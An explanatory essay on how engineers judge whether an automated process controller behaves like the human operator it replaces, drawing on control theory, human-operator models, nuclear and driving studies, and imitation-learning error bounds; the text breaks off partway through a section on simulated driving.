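# Testing whether an automated controller behaves like the human operator it replaces

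## What counts as behaving like the operator

Many industrial and transport systems, including chemical plants, power stations, air traffic control centres and road vehicles, depend to some degree on a person who watches instruments and adjusts controls to keep something within limits. This person is the operator, what they control is the process, and the screens and indicators they watch are the display. A replacement controller is an automated system that takes over the operator's decisions. Whoever is responsible for the process needs some grounds for trusting the controller.

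A common way to get those grounds is to record what the controller does and compare it with what human operators do in the same circumstances. This requires no knowledge of the controller's design, which helps when the manufacturer keeps the design secret or when a learning algorithm produced one that nobody can easily explain. But "it behaves identically to the operator" can mean at least four different things, and a controller can satisfy one and fail another.

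### The control loop

Murrill's *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory* describes a process by three kinds of quantity. A controlled quantity is one somebody wants to hold at a desired value, called the set point. A manipulated quantity, usually a flow through a valve, is one somebody can change directly. Disturbances push the controlled quantity away from its set point. In a heated house, the room temperature is the controlled quantity, the fuel flow to the furnace is the manipulated quantity, and the weather and the number of people in the room are disturbances.

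Under manual control, the operator is part of the control loop. A sensor measures the process and a display shows the measurement. The operator compares it with the set point and moves an actuator, the device that changes the flow. The process responds, the reading changes, and the operator checks it again. Murrill points out that the set point in manual control exists only in the operator's mind.

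Automatic feedback control has the same structure. A lecture from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, lists its parts as process, sensor, controller and actuator, so the controller takes the operator's place. It receives the sensor's signal directly, compares it with a set point that somebody has entered as a number, and calculates a new valve position from the difference. The display is no longer part of the loop, but it stays in the control room so that people can watch the process and the controller.

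Some of the operator's work may not pass to the controller. In *Understanding Process Dynamics and Control*, Kravaris and Kookos describe an operator who adjusts a valve through the day to keep a stream near its desired temperature, or set point, and who can also change the set point for reasons further down the plant. A simple controller takes over only the valve adjustments. An operator may also see a disturbance coming and move the valve before the controlled quantity changes, which is called feedforward control. Murrill notes that people often still choose the set points, although this work is increasingly automated too. Anyone comparing a controller with "the operator" should therefore state which part of the operator's job the comparison covers.

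### An operator and a tank

An invented example helps separate the different meanings. An operator watches a tank's liquid level on a screen and aims to keep it at 100 cm. The level must stay between 80 and 120 cm, and the operator must answer an alarm that sounds at either limit. The operator's only control is an inlet valve, which can be set anywhere from 0 to 100%. Equipment downstream draws liquid out at a varying rate.

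Suppose that 10 litres raise the level by 1 cm and each percentage point of valve opening lets in 1 litre a minute. If *u* is the valve opening in per cent and *d* is the outflow in litres a minute, the level changes by (*u* − *d*)/10 cm a minute. With the valve at 50% and an outflow of 50 litres a minute, the level stays constant. If the outflow rises to 60 and the valve stays at 50%, the level falls by 1 cm a minute and reaches the lower alarm after 20 minutes.

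The operator looks at the screen every few minutes, leaves small deviations alone and moves the valve in round steps of 5 or 10 points. On an ordinary shift the level varies between about 92 and 108 cm. The replacement controller reads the level every second and can move the valve by a fraction of a point.

### Four meanings of "identical"

A claim that the controller behaves identically to this operator could mean any of the following:

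- The same output at every moment. Given the same history of levels and alarms, the controller puts the valve exactly where the operator would have put it.
- The same distribution of outputs. In like situations the controller makes the same moves as often as the operator does, though not necessarily on the same occasions.
- Outcomes at least as good. The level stays within its limits as reliably as it did under the operator, whatever the valve does along the way.
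- The same internal method. The controller arrives at its valve positions by the same steps as the operator.

Even the operator could not meet a standard that required a match at every moment. The same person might respond to the same falling level by opening the valve at 14:03 on one day and at 14:05 on another. Ashby (1956) discusses the general problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a founding text on control in machines and living things. When the same apparent state leads to different results, an investigator can take more variables into account and see whether the irregularity disappears. For example, the operator may have acted early on the days when a colleague downstream had telephoned. If adding variables doesn't help, the investigator can look for regularity in averages instead of at each step.

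The distributions of the controller's and the operator's actions have to agree within each kind of situation, so someone has to decide which situations are alike. Suppose the outflow is 40 litres a minute for half the day and 60 for the other half, and the operator sets the valve to 40% and 60% to match. A faulty controller that swapped the two settings would also spend half the day at each, so its totals would agree with the operator's. But when 60 litres a minute were leaving, only 40 would be entering, and the level would fall from 100 cm to the lower alarm in ten minutes.

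A controller can also fail both of these comparisons because it is better at the job. If it holds the level between 99 and 101 cm with hundreds of tiny valve movements, its outputs look nothing like the operator's. Its outcomes are at least as good, provided that holding the level so steadily causes no problems elsewhere, such as wear on the valve.

At a synthetic rubber company's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators had to set two valves by hand to hold the liquid level in a distillation column, because the plant's conventional controllers could not manage it. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the replacement, reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. Nearly a year of field testing followed before the plant formally adopted it. The company reported that the controller used 40% less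 steam than manual control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff give a working range of plus or minus 5% around the target level and mention valve movements "that humans would never think of". During the first 35 days, operators telephoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could switch the system off.

Those operators were reacting to outputs that looked different from their own, while the case for the controller was based on outcomes. The evidence is limited because Yokogawa sells the system and neither account gives a figure for how closely the operators had held the level, so the steam saving is the only direct numerical comparison with manual control. Still, nobody involved claimed that the controller copied the operators, and copying them would have lost much of the benefit.

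British law on self-driving vehicles takes a similar approach. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The official legislation site still lists the section as not yet in force. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, accepts that automated driving "may look and feel different to a human". It cites research by Waymo, a US operator of driverless cars, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department cautions that such findings come from one operator and may not apply to others. Crash counts like this can support a claim about outcomes without any comparison of how the car and a human driver steer.

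When the department asked the public what careful and competent driving meant, however, people mostly described conduct, such as noticing hazards and adapting to conditions, and seldom mentioned results. This may be a sensible way to judge driving, because serious crashes are rare and an examiner can see conduct on an ordinary drive.

The claim about internal method differs in kind, because neither the valve record nor the level record contains the method. In cognitive science, according to *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in a University of Southampton discussion archive, "weak equivalence" is a match in input and output performance only, while "strong equivalence" requires an exact match at the level of the programme. The hardware may differ in either case.

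Suppose a second production line starts at 14:00 every weekday and raises the tank's outflow from 50 to 60 litres a minute. The operator notices the level dropping and opens the valve to 60% at about 14:04. A controller with a timer that opens the valve to 60% at 14:04 would leave much the same record on those days. If the second line does not run one weekday, the operator sees a steady level and does nothing, but the timer still opens the valve, and the tank reaches its upper alarm 20 minutes later.

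A controller's method matters because it determines what the controller will do in situations that nobody has yet watched. Few plant managers would insist that a controller reason as a person does. A different method may be sound, and the steady controller's probably is.

### The black box

Ashby's book also contains the standard account of what an outside observer can learn. An engineer has a sealed box. He may apply any voltages or shocks he likes to its input terminals and observe what he can at its output terminals, and he has to infer what he can about the contents without opening the box. This problem literally arose when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide whether to return it for repair or scrap it. Ashby compares the experimenter to a ship's engineer sitting before a set of levers and a row of dials.

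The engineer works from a time-ordered record of inputs and outputs, which Ashby calls a protocol. For the tank controller, two lines might read: 14:00, level 100 cm, valve 50%; 14:04, level 96 cm, valve 60%. Anyone studying the box can learn only what rearranging this record reveals. Fields (2016), in *Building the Observer into the System*, uses this limit to define a black box as a system about which no observer can have more information, apart from guesses, than a finite list of observed input-output transitions contains.

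A list of the operator's responses to each input does not determine the mechanism that produces them. Ashby's example is an electrical network that must conduct only when two relays are both energised. Two contacts in series will do this, and so will indefinitely many other networks. Philosophers have imagined an extreme case in which a lookup table of stored replies imitates a mind.

There is still a good practical argument for treating controllers as black boxes. Fields observes that engineers design components to be interchangeable with any replacement that has the same input-output behaviour, so that the larger system performs as before. The controller affects the tank only through the valve. If two controllers were behaviourally equivalent in the strict sense, giving the same outputs for every possible history of inputs, swapping them would make no difference to the tank. The argument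 is sound, but it requires agreement over every possible history, and the observer has only a finite list of observations.

Ashby's engineer can apply any input he likes to the black box, but a person comparing a controller with an operator often can't. Someone who only watches a working plant sees only the inputs that happen to occur, and years may pass without a burst pipe or a failed sensor. The operator is also a kind of black box, although the operator can answer questions.

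### Turing's imitation game

The best-known proposal for judging a machine by its outputs is older than Ashby's book. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something less vague. He began with a party game in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

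Turing's game uses typed messages so that only the answers count, not appearance or voice. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but held that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game satisfactorily. A machine can therefore succeed in his game by producing outputs that pass as human, even if its method is not human.

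Turing also saw that an interrogator could set the machine arithmetic problems, and that it would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. Similarly, the steady tank controller would have to let the level wander to pass with a judge who knew how operators behave. Deliberate mistakes might be reasonable in a game about thinking, but in a control room they would make the controller worse at its job.

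The same paper gives a small example of why present outputs can mislead. A wheel with three positions clicks forward once a second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in only one position. When the lamp is dark, the wheel may be in either of the other two positions, and the next click lights the lamp from only one of them. Two wheels with dark lamps can therefore look the same now and differ after the next click. The wheel's position is its internal state, meaning what a machine stores from one moment to the next and does not necessarily show.

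Anyone who would hand over the tank because the controller has behaved like the operator has two questions to answer. The first is how well observers can show that the outputs are the same, given that operators vary, records are limited and people see the process only through a display. The second is what we could infer from identical outputs about how the controller works and what it will do when the second line stays shut.

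## Recording human performance as the standard

Comparing a replacement controller with a human operator requires a description of what the operator does, called the human reference. It may be a set of recordings or a mathematical model fitted to them. Engineers began making such models during the Second World War, when Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, studied how people steered a power-driven gun onto its target. According to McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), Tustin hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error a gunner saw and the movement the gunner made, so that twice the error would produce about twice the movement. The existing theory of automatic control would then apply to people as well.

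### A linear response and a remnant

In the usual laboratory task, a screen shows the operator only the error, meaning the gap between a moving target and the object under control, and the operator uses a stick to keep the gap at zero. The target's motion looks random, so the operator can't predict it. In one set of tests that McRuer and Krendel describe, a professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger while an analogue computer simulated the process being controlled.

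In the first test the stick set the speed at which the object moved, much as the tank's valve sets the speed at which the level changes. When the record of the stick was shifted back by 0.14 seconds, it looked like a scaled copy of the record of the error, apart from a few small wiggles. In symbols,

*c*(*t*) = *K* × *e*(*t* − τ) + *n*(*t*)

where *c* is the position of the stick at time *t*, *e* is the error, *K* is how strongly the pilot reacted to it, τ is the delay, and *n* is everything left over. Tustin called the leftover part the remnant. A description of this kind, a linear response plus a remnant, is a quasi-linear model.

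The remnant is whatever the linear model leaves unexplained. It may include tremor, a lapse of attention or a change of tactics, and the model does not separate them. If the same pilot repeats the run, the linear part should be much the same, but the remnant will differ. A fair human reference therefore includes both a curve and the width of the band around it. The curve is itself an estimate, because the remnant adds noise to the measurements. Levison (1985) described how to calculate an operator's average response over a set of trials, along with its standard error, which measures how uncertain that average is.

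### The crossover model

The same pilot then controlled other simulated processes, and behaved differently with each.

| What the pilot controlled | What the pilot's output followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An object whose speed the stick set | The error | 0.14 s |
| The same, but slow to respond to the stick | The error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| An object whose acceleration the stick set | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |
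| An object that ran away if left alone | The error | 0.07 s |

These figures come from one person, and the researchers judged the delays by eye, sliding one trace over another. The pattern is still informative. When the process was sluggish, the pilot anticipated by reacting to how fast the error was growing, which took longer.

Although the pilot changed, the pilot and the process taken together changed very little. McRuer and Krendel express this in the crossover model:

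Y_p(jω) × Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

The symbol ω is a signal's frequency, or how fast it swings back and forth, in radians per second (one full cycle is about 6.3 radians). Y_p describes how much the person enlarges or shrinks a swing at that frequency and how much they delay it, and Y_c describes the same for the process. The symbol j is the square root of minus one, which engineers use to keep track of timing. Dividing by jω makes faster swings come through more weakly and delays every swing by a quarter of a cycle. The term e^(−jωτ) adds a delay of τ seconds, mostly the person's reaction time. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the person and process together neither enlarge nor shrink the signal.

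The model makes several predictions from just two numbers, ω_c and τ:

- The operator will follow target movements much slower than ω_c closely, and will have almost no effect on movements much faster than it.
- The loop is stable only if ω_c × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Beyond that, each correction arrives so late that it makes the next error bigger.
- For slow targets, the error at each frequency is about ω/ω_c of the target's movement. If the target's movement is spread evenly over frequencies up to ω_i, squaring and averaging gives a mean squared error of one third of (ω_i/ω_c)², as a fraction of the target's own mean square. With ω_i at 1 and ω_c at 4, this is about 2%.

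Suppose the tank's operator moves the valve by 2.5 points for every centimetre of error, but always acts on a reading four minutes old. Each point changes the level by 0.1 cm a minute, so ω_c is 0.25 radians a minute and ω_c × τ is 1. By the stability rule, the level swings a little and settles. Moving the valve by 5 points per centimetre would double the product to 2, and the swings would grow until an alarm sounded.

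The crossover model doesn't fit the tank operator well, because it describes someone who gives a single task full attention, and the tank operator only glances at the screen now and then. MathWorks, which includes the model as a component in its software, warns in its documentation that the component is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for a sudden step in the input. The outflow's jump from 50 to 60 litres a minute is such a step.

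The model also implies that recordings of an operator can become outdated when the equipment changes. McRuer and Krendel quote two researchers who complained, decades earlier, that a pilot who flies one machine by certain laws can't be assumed to fly another by the same laws. Jagacinski and Flach likewise suggest looking for what stays constant in the human and the environment together. If the plant fits a slower valve, recordings made with the old valve no longer show what the operator would do. Changes in training, instructions, fatigue and the display have the same effect to a lesser degree, and McRuer and Krendel list them all among the things that alter a pilot's response.

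### Different people at the same controls

People can differ widely in how they do the same task with the same equipment. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log each person's control actions and the state of the aircraft at the time. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. A program then turned the logs into decision trees, which are branching sets of tests on quantities such as height and heading, with a control setting at the end of each branch.

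The researchers built each autopilot from one pilot's flights instead of pooling all 90. The pilots flew the same planned route, but their styles differed so much that mixing their flights would have given the learning program conflicting examples. If one pilot starts a turn early and banks gently while another starts late and banks hard, a compromise between them may miss the turn. An autopilot built from one pilot's flights can closely resemble that pilot and still look wrong to someone who compares it with the other two.

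Nuclear plant operators follow written procedures step by step, which ought to make them behave more alike. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) recorded 20 professional operators from Korean plants and 20 nuclear engineering students on a simplified reactor simulator. The study, for the US Idaho National Laboratory, used four routine scenarios, such as starting the reactor up or shutting it down, and six with a fault, such as a failed pump or a ruptured steam generator tube. Each person did three routine scenarios and three with a fault, chosen at random.

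| Average per task | Operators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Time, all scenarios | 4.8 s | 5.1 s |
| Time, routine scenarios | 6.2 s | 5.6 s |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 6 | 9 |
| Control manipulations | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The overall difference in time between operators and students was not statistically significant, but its direction depended on the scenario. Operators were slower than students in routine scenarios. Judging from the averages, they were faster when something had gone wrong, taking about 3.4 seconds per task against the students' 4.7. Anyone who recorded only routine shifts and treated speed as a sign of skill would have ranked the students above the operators.

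The two groups also touched the controls about equally often, although the students made 50% more errors. Eye-tracking suggested that in routine scenarios the operators mostly watched the core temperature, while the students also looked often at the control rod position and the power controls. Park and colleagues think the operators knew which reading mattered. Counting control movements alone would have missed these differences. However, the simulator was much simpler than a control room, and the operators had only about two hours of training on it, so the figures shouldn't be taken to show how operators perform at their own plants.

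Experienced operators are scarce and expensive to test, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a practical reason to ask whether novices can stand in for them. In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) compared 71 students with 18 experts on the same touchscreen simulator, and with 30 other experts on a traditional simulator with physical controls. The students and the experts on the touchscreen did not differ significantly in overall workload, either in their own ratings or in physiological measures such as heart rate variability and brain activity.

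This result is much narrower than the paper's title. The study compared how hard people found the work, and two people can find a job equally hard while doing different things with the controls. The researchers had also simplified the students' tasks, aiming for a workload like that of experts. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023), a report on the same programme, explains that the tests with novices had to leave out tasks that depend on deep knowledge of the plant. Those are probably the tasks on which novices and experts differ most. *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the expert participants as formerly licensed, so they weren't a sample of working operators.

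Both reports explain in a footnote that real operators can take many paths to a successful outcome, which makes them awkward subjects for a controlled experiment. To keep the sessions alike, the researchers had a member of their own team act as senior operator. This was sensible for measuring workload, but it removes some of the variation that a human reference ought to contain.

### Which human is the standard

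Whoever designs the test has to choose whose performance to use as the standard. An average is easy to calculate, but averaging several operators' styles may produce a style that nobody uses. Using the best performer requires deciding what to measure, since the fastest person in a simulator may not make the fewest errors. A top score among twenty people is also partly luck. Another option is a newly licensed operator, who has met a formal requirement. Some researchers have put controllers through trainee examinations for this reason, but an examination samples only part of the job.

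Regulators of automated driving have mostly chosen a competent driver as the standard, but they have defined this driver in very different ways. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, includes a driver model to help decide which collisions a system should be able to prevent. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver is assumed to notice once that car has strayed 0.375 metres sideways from its normal position, then take 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g* (about 7.6 metres per second squared), and the driver does not swerve.

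With these numbers, if the car ahead is 10 metres per second slower, the gap closes by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by about 4 metres after that. The driver therefore needs a gap of roughly 21 metres to avoid a collision. Someone who reacted half a second later would need 26. If the gap is between 21 and 26 metres, whether a crash counts as preventable depends on which driver the regulator uses as the standard.

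The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives no reaction time or braking rate for the careful and competent driver it uses as a benchmark. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which also uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough) rather than on one braking model for every situation.

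Two engineers who use the numerical model to test the same car should reach the same answer, but the model covers only a few kinds of event in a motorway lane. The verbal standard can apply to situations such as a child near an ice cream van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but two assessors may disagree about what a careful driver would have done. Crash rates describe an actual population of drivers, which neither the model nor the verbal standard does, but they mix careful drivers with tired and drunk ones.

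For the tank, the plant could write its own version, stating that a competent operator notices a steady fall of 1 cm a minute within five minutes, corrects the valve within another minute, and never lets the level reach an alarm unless the outflow exceeds the valve's capacity. This is easier to test against than six months of raw recordings, but it leaves out anything the writer didn't think of.

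### What the record leaves out

The tank's log records levels, alarms and valve positions, but not phone calls. Suppose a colleague calls at 13:55 to say that the second line will start at 14:00, and the operator opens the valve to 60% at 13:59. The log will show a large valve movement while the level was steady. An analyst who fits a linear response to the level will put this movement in the remnant, along with tremor and inattention, though it may have been a highly skilful response to the call.

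The laboratory task is designed to avoid such problems, since the pilot sees only the error and can't predict the target, whereas people constantly predict in ordinary work. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, found that autopilots learned from human flights performed better when the learning method allowed for the pilots' reaction times and anticipation of the next goal. Without such a correction, a log pairs each action with the situation at that moment, even though the pilot may have been responding to something a second earlier or preparing for something still to come.

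Other work leaves even less trace in the log. If the inlet valve sticks, the operator may ask someone in the plant to hit it with a mallet or open a bypass by hand. The log then shows only that the valve did not respond and the level recovered anyway. A controller trained on that log might learn to wait when a valve sticks.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, described more of this hidden work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noted that operators may come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. This preparation involves no control actions, but it affects the ones that follow. Bainbridge mainly argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People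 are poor at watching a display on which little happens, and their manual skill fades without practice, yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual and skill matters most.

Comparing a controller with the operator it replaces assumes that nothing else in the plant will change. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised this idea of substitution. "MABA-MABA" refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers used to divide up work. Dekker and Woods argued that people and machines do not have fixed strengths that can be swapped one for one. Giving a task to a machine changes the tasks left to people and creates new ones, such as working out what the machine is doing and why.

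A controller could match every valve movement in the reference and the plant could still become less safe. Suppose the operator has always answered the tank's alarms within 30 seconds, but was also checking the screen every few minutes to set the valve, and so usually knew what the level had been doing. Once the controller sets the valve, the operator has little reason to look. The next alarm may reach someone who hasn't seen the screen for three hours and doesn't know whether the controller has failed, the sensor has failed or the second line has started early. The colleague downstream may also stop telephoning, because there is no longer anyone to tell.

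Recordings of a human operator are good evidence of what a workable valve movement looks like under the conditions in which the operator made it. But they can't show how quickly people will respond to alarms when they are supervising the controller instead of operating the valves themselves. Measuring that requires testing the controller together with the people who will supervise it.

### Mistakes in the reference

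A faithful record of human work includes human mistakes, and this distorts the comparison. Suppose an operator gets 6 tasks wrong in every 1,000, the average error rate that Park and colleagues found among professionals, and each task has one right answer. Three controllers attempt the same 1,000 tasks:

- One copies the operator exactly, mistakes included, and agrees on all 1,000.
- One makes no mistakes and agrees on 994.
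- One makes six mistakes on other tasks, and agrees on 988.

Scoring by agreement ranks the copy first and the perfect controller second. It also makes the third controller look worse than the copy, though both make the same number of errors. The problem gets worse as agreement rises, because a large share of the remaining disagreements may be cases where the human was wrong.

Mistakes can also widen the band of acceptable performance. The tank's level might usually fall no lower than about 92 cm, but drop to 82 cm, almost to the lower alarm, on one night when the operator dozed off. If the records include that night, a controller that let the level fall to 83 cm every night would be within the range of human performance and would pass.

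One remedy is to clean the record, and Sammut and colleagues found that their learning program did some of this by accident. The pilots' logs contained stray movements and corrections after moments of inattention, but the program pruned branches that rested on few examples, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. However, pruning can also remove well-judged responses to emergencies, because they are rare too.

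Sorting the mistakes by hand requires a definition of a mistake. Park and colleagues counted departures from the written procedure, which is reasonable in a simulator whose procedures fit its scenarios. In a real plant, the same rule would count the bypass that saved the tank as an error. Some apparent mistakes are caused by the equipment. Dickerson and Hughes Green (2025) reexamined the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's data in *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations* and found that both students and former operators had to repeat actions on the touchscreen, generally more often for controls near the very top or bottom. A controller connected directly to the process doesn't need to reproduce a second tap made because the first one didn't register.

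People who know the job have to go through the recordings and mark which actions the controller should match, which it should avoid and which don't matter. They should do this before they see the controller's outputs, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss any action the controller failed to copy as the operator's mistake.

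## Comparing outputs in replay, in parallel and in control

Engineers can compare the controller with the human reference in three ways. In a replay test, the controller receives recorded situations, and its outputs don't affect what comes next. In shadow running, it receives live data while the operator keeps control, and engineers only record its outputs. In a closed-loop trial, its outputs move the valve, on the real tank or in a simulator.

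### Replay tests

A replay test runs the tank controller on the log of a past shift. For each minute, an engineer gives the controller the levels, alarms and valve positions up to that minute, notes the valve position it calculates, and compares this with the position the operator chose. The engineer then moves to the next minute of the log, using the level recorded under the operator. The test is cheap and safe, and another engineer can repeat it exactly.

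The simplest score is the average difference between the two valve positions. Squaring the differences before averaging gives large ones more weight. For discrete actions, such as answering an alarm, engineers can count how often the controller and the operator agree, but this count is misleading when one action is much more common than the others. If the operator moves the valve in 12 of the 720 minutes of a 12-hour shift, a controller that never moves it agrees with the operator in 98.3% of the minutes.

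The same thing happens with recordings of real driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) scored models that chose between accelerating, braking, going left and going right. One model matched the human driver 78% of the time overall but only 32% of the time in turns. Another scored 83% overall and 51% in turns, so the overall figures greatly understated how much the two models differed in turns.

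Timing needs a separate measure. If the controller opens the valve from 50% to 60% at 14:02 and the operator did so at 14:04, their outputs differ by 10 points for two minutes, although the earlier move may well be better. Engineers can pair each of the operator's moves with the nearest similar move by the controller and record the time difference. They can also compare how often each valve position occurs, but not how well the two held the level, because the log contains only the level that the operator produced.

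This matters because equal errors can have very different consequences. Imagine a quiet shift with a steady outflow of 50 litres a minute, the valve at 50% and the level at 100 cm. Two controllers both calculate 51% for every minute of it:

- One reacts to the level, closing the valve by 2.5 points for every centimetre above 100. If it ran the tank, the level would rise by 0.4 cm, the valve would return to 50%, and the level would stay there.
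- The other copies the reading of an outflow meter that reads 1 litre a minute too high, and ignores the level. If it ran the tank, the level would rise by 0.1 cm a minute and reach the upper alarm after 200 minutes.

Their replay scores are identical. The log never shows the level creeping up, because the operator didn't let it.

### Shadow running

Shadow running uses live signals instead of the log. The controller receives the same readings as the operator at the same time, and engineers record its outputs next to the operator's actions. Researchers are planning such a trial in UK airspace. The comparisons are the same as in replay, but shadow running also tests whether the controller can handle late or missing signals and the current condition of the equipment. A shadow run takes as long as the work itself, and rare disturbances may not occur in that time.

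Operators can comment on the controller's suggestions while they still remember the situation. But if they see the suggestions before they act, they may follow them, and the agreement rate will then partly measure the controller's influence on them. Hiding the suggestions until after the shift avoids this.

Shadow running has the same flaw as replay. Because the operator is still correcting the level, the controller never encounters the situations that its own errors would create. If it calculates a valve position that would slowly overfill the tank, nothing happens, and a minute later it receives a normal reading again.

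The flaw can also make a good controller look bad. Many industrial controllers respond to the sum of past deviations as well as to the current one. If the operator is content to leave the level at 98 cm for an hour, a controller that adds 0.1 points of valve opening per minute for each centimetre of deviation will have added 12 points. Had it been controlling the tank, it would have raised the level early and the total would have stayed small. Engineers therefore need to reset such a controller regularly during shadow running, or make it track the operator's valve position.

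### Closed-loop trials

In a closed-loop trial, the level responds to the controller. Engineers record the level, the valve positions, the alarms and every time a person intervenes. Because the controller's errors now affect the process, the trial shows whether the controller can recover from them.

The comparison with the operator also has to change, because valve positions can no longer be compared minute by minute. Once the controller has let the level reach 104 cm when the operator's log has it at 99 cm, the log no longer shows what the operator would have done. Engineers instead run the controller through many shifts and compare the resulting trajectories as a group with the operator's. For instance, they can compare how long the level spends outside 92 to 108 cm, how low it falls when the second line starts, and how many minutes it takes to return.

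In a simulator, the controller can fail without causing damage and engineers can simulate a burst pipe at any time, but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches the real tank. On the real tank, the operator will step in before the level gets near an alarm. This is necessary, but it prevents engineers from seeing whether the controller would have recovered without help.

Choosing a score is harder too, because even a closed-loop trial can rank the same controllers differently depending on what engineers measure. Codevilla and colleagues measured simulated driving by how many trips a model completed, how far it got towards its goal on average, and how far it drove between infractions such as collisions. The correlation between the last two measures was only 0.44, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

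### How small errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed what happens when a program learns to copy an expert from examples and then acts by itself. They pointed out that the learned controller influences the situations it meets later, so it can't be judged as if somebody else had chosen them. Their central result is a bound on how much this can worsen the controller's performance.

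Suppose a task has *T* steps, each scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the operator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let εₜ be the chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the operator at step *t*, in situations that the operator reaches. The average of these chances over all *T* steps, ε, is the error rate that a replay test estimates.

Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the operator would have done, so it is still in a situation that the operator would have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε_t. In the worst case it never recovers, and each remaining step costs 1. There are never more than *T* of these, so over the whole task

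extra cost ≤ ε₁*T* + ε₂*T* + … + ε_T *T* = *T* × (ε*T*) = ε*T*²

Now suppose the imitator gets back on course after one bad step, and makes mistakes no more often in the situations its mistakes lead to. Each mistake then adds 1 to the total instead of *T*, and the expected total is at most ε*T*.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the first total is 1,000 and the second is 1. The total for a task of 1,000 steps can't exceed 1,000, so the bound for an imitator that can't recover is uninformative. For this reason, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of *T* and ε*T*². It attributes the squared term to the imitator's inability to get back on track.

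An average error rate of one in a thousand can still allow complete failure. Over 1,000 steps, it amounts to one mistake per run, and if that mistake always comes at the first step, an imitator that never recovers loses the whole run. If each step instead has an independent 0.001 chance of a mistake, about 37% of runs contain no mistake, and an imitator that never recovers loses 368 steps on average. One that recovers immediately loses only one step on average, but a replay test gives the same ε for both.

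Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that learning from recordings alone need not lead to quadratic growth. Their analysis uses a training score that penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. If the expert follows one fixed rule throughout the task and the learner can represent that rule, the guaranteed cost for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to *T*. This result is more useful for training an imitator than for judging a finished controller with a replay error of 0.001, because the derivation above still applies to that controller.

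Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a more pessimistic result for actions such as steering angles and valve positions. An imitator almost never matches these exactly, so it makes small errors at nearly every step instead of occasional mistakes. They proved that the ratio of its error in use to its error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the process is stable, meaning that disturbances die away quickly on their own, and the expert's behaviour is smooth and free of randomness. At 1% growth per step, for instance, an error becomes about 21,000 times larger over 1,000 steps.

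The result applies to imitators that are themselves smooth and deterministic. Simchowitz and colleagues list the ways to avoid it: an imitator whose output can jump, one that uses more than the current state, one whose randomness varies strongly with the situation, or expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations.

The tank shows why spread matters, although it is a simpler case than the one in the proof. If an operator held the level at exactly 100 cm with the valve at 50%, the log would contain one situation and one action. A controller that opened the valve by 2.5 points for every centimetre *above* 100 would match that log perfectly. If it controlled the tank, it would turn a 1 mm deviation into a 20 cm one in about 21 minutes. Recordings show less about how to correct deviations when the operator keeps the level steadier.

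### Similar errors, different driving

Codevilla and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained 45 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to steer a car through a simulated town from camera images. The networks imitated an "expert", another program that had access to an exact map and the position of every other vehicle. At several points in each network's training, the researchers measured its steering error on recordings of the expert's driving, then let it steer and counted how many trips it completed.

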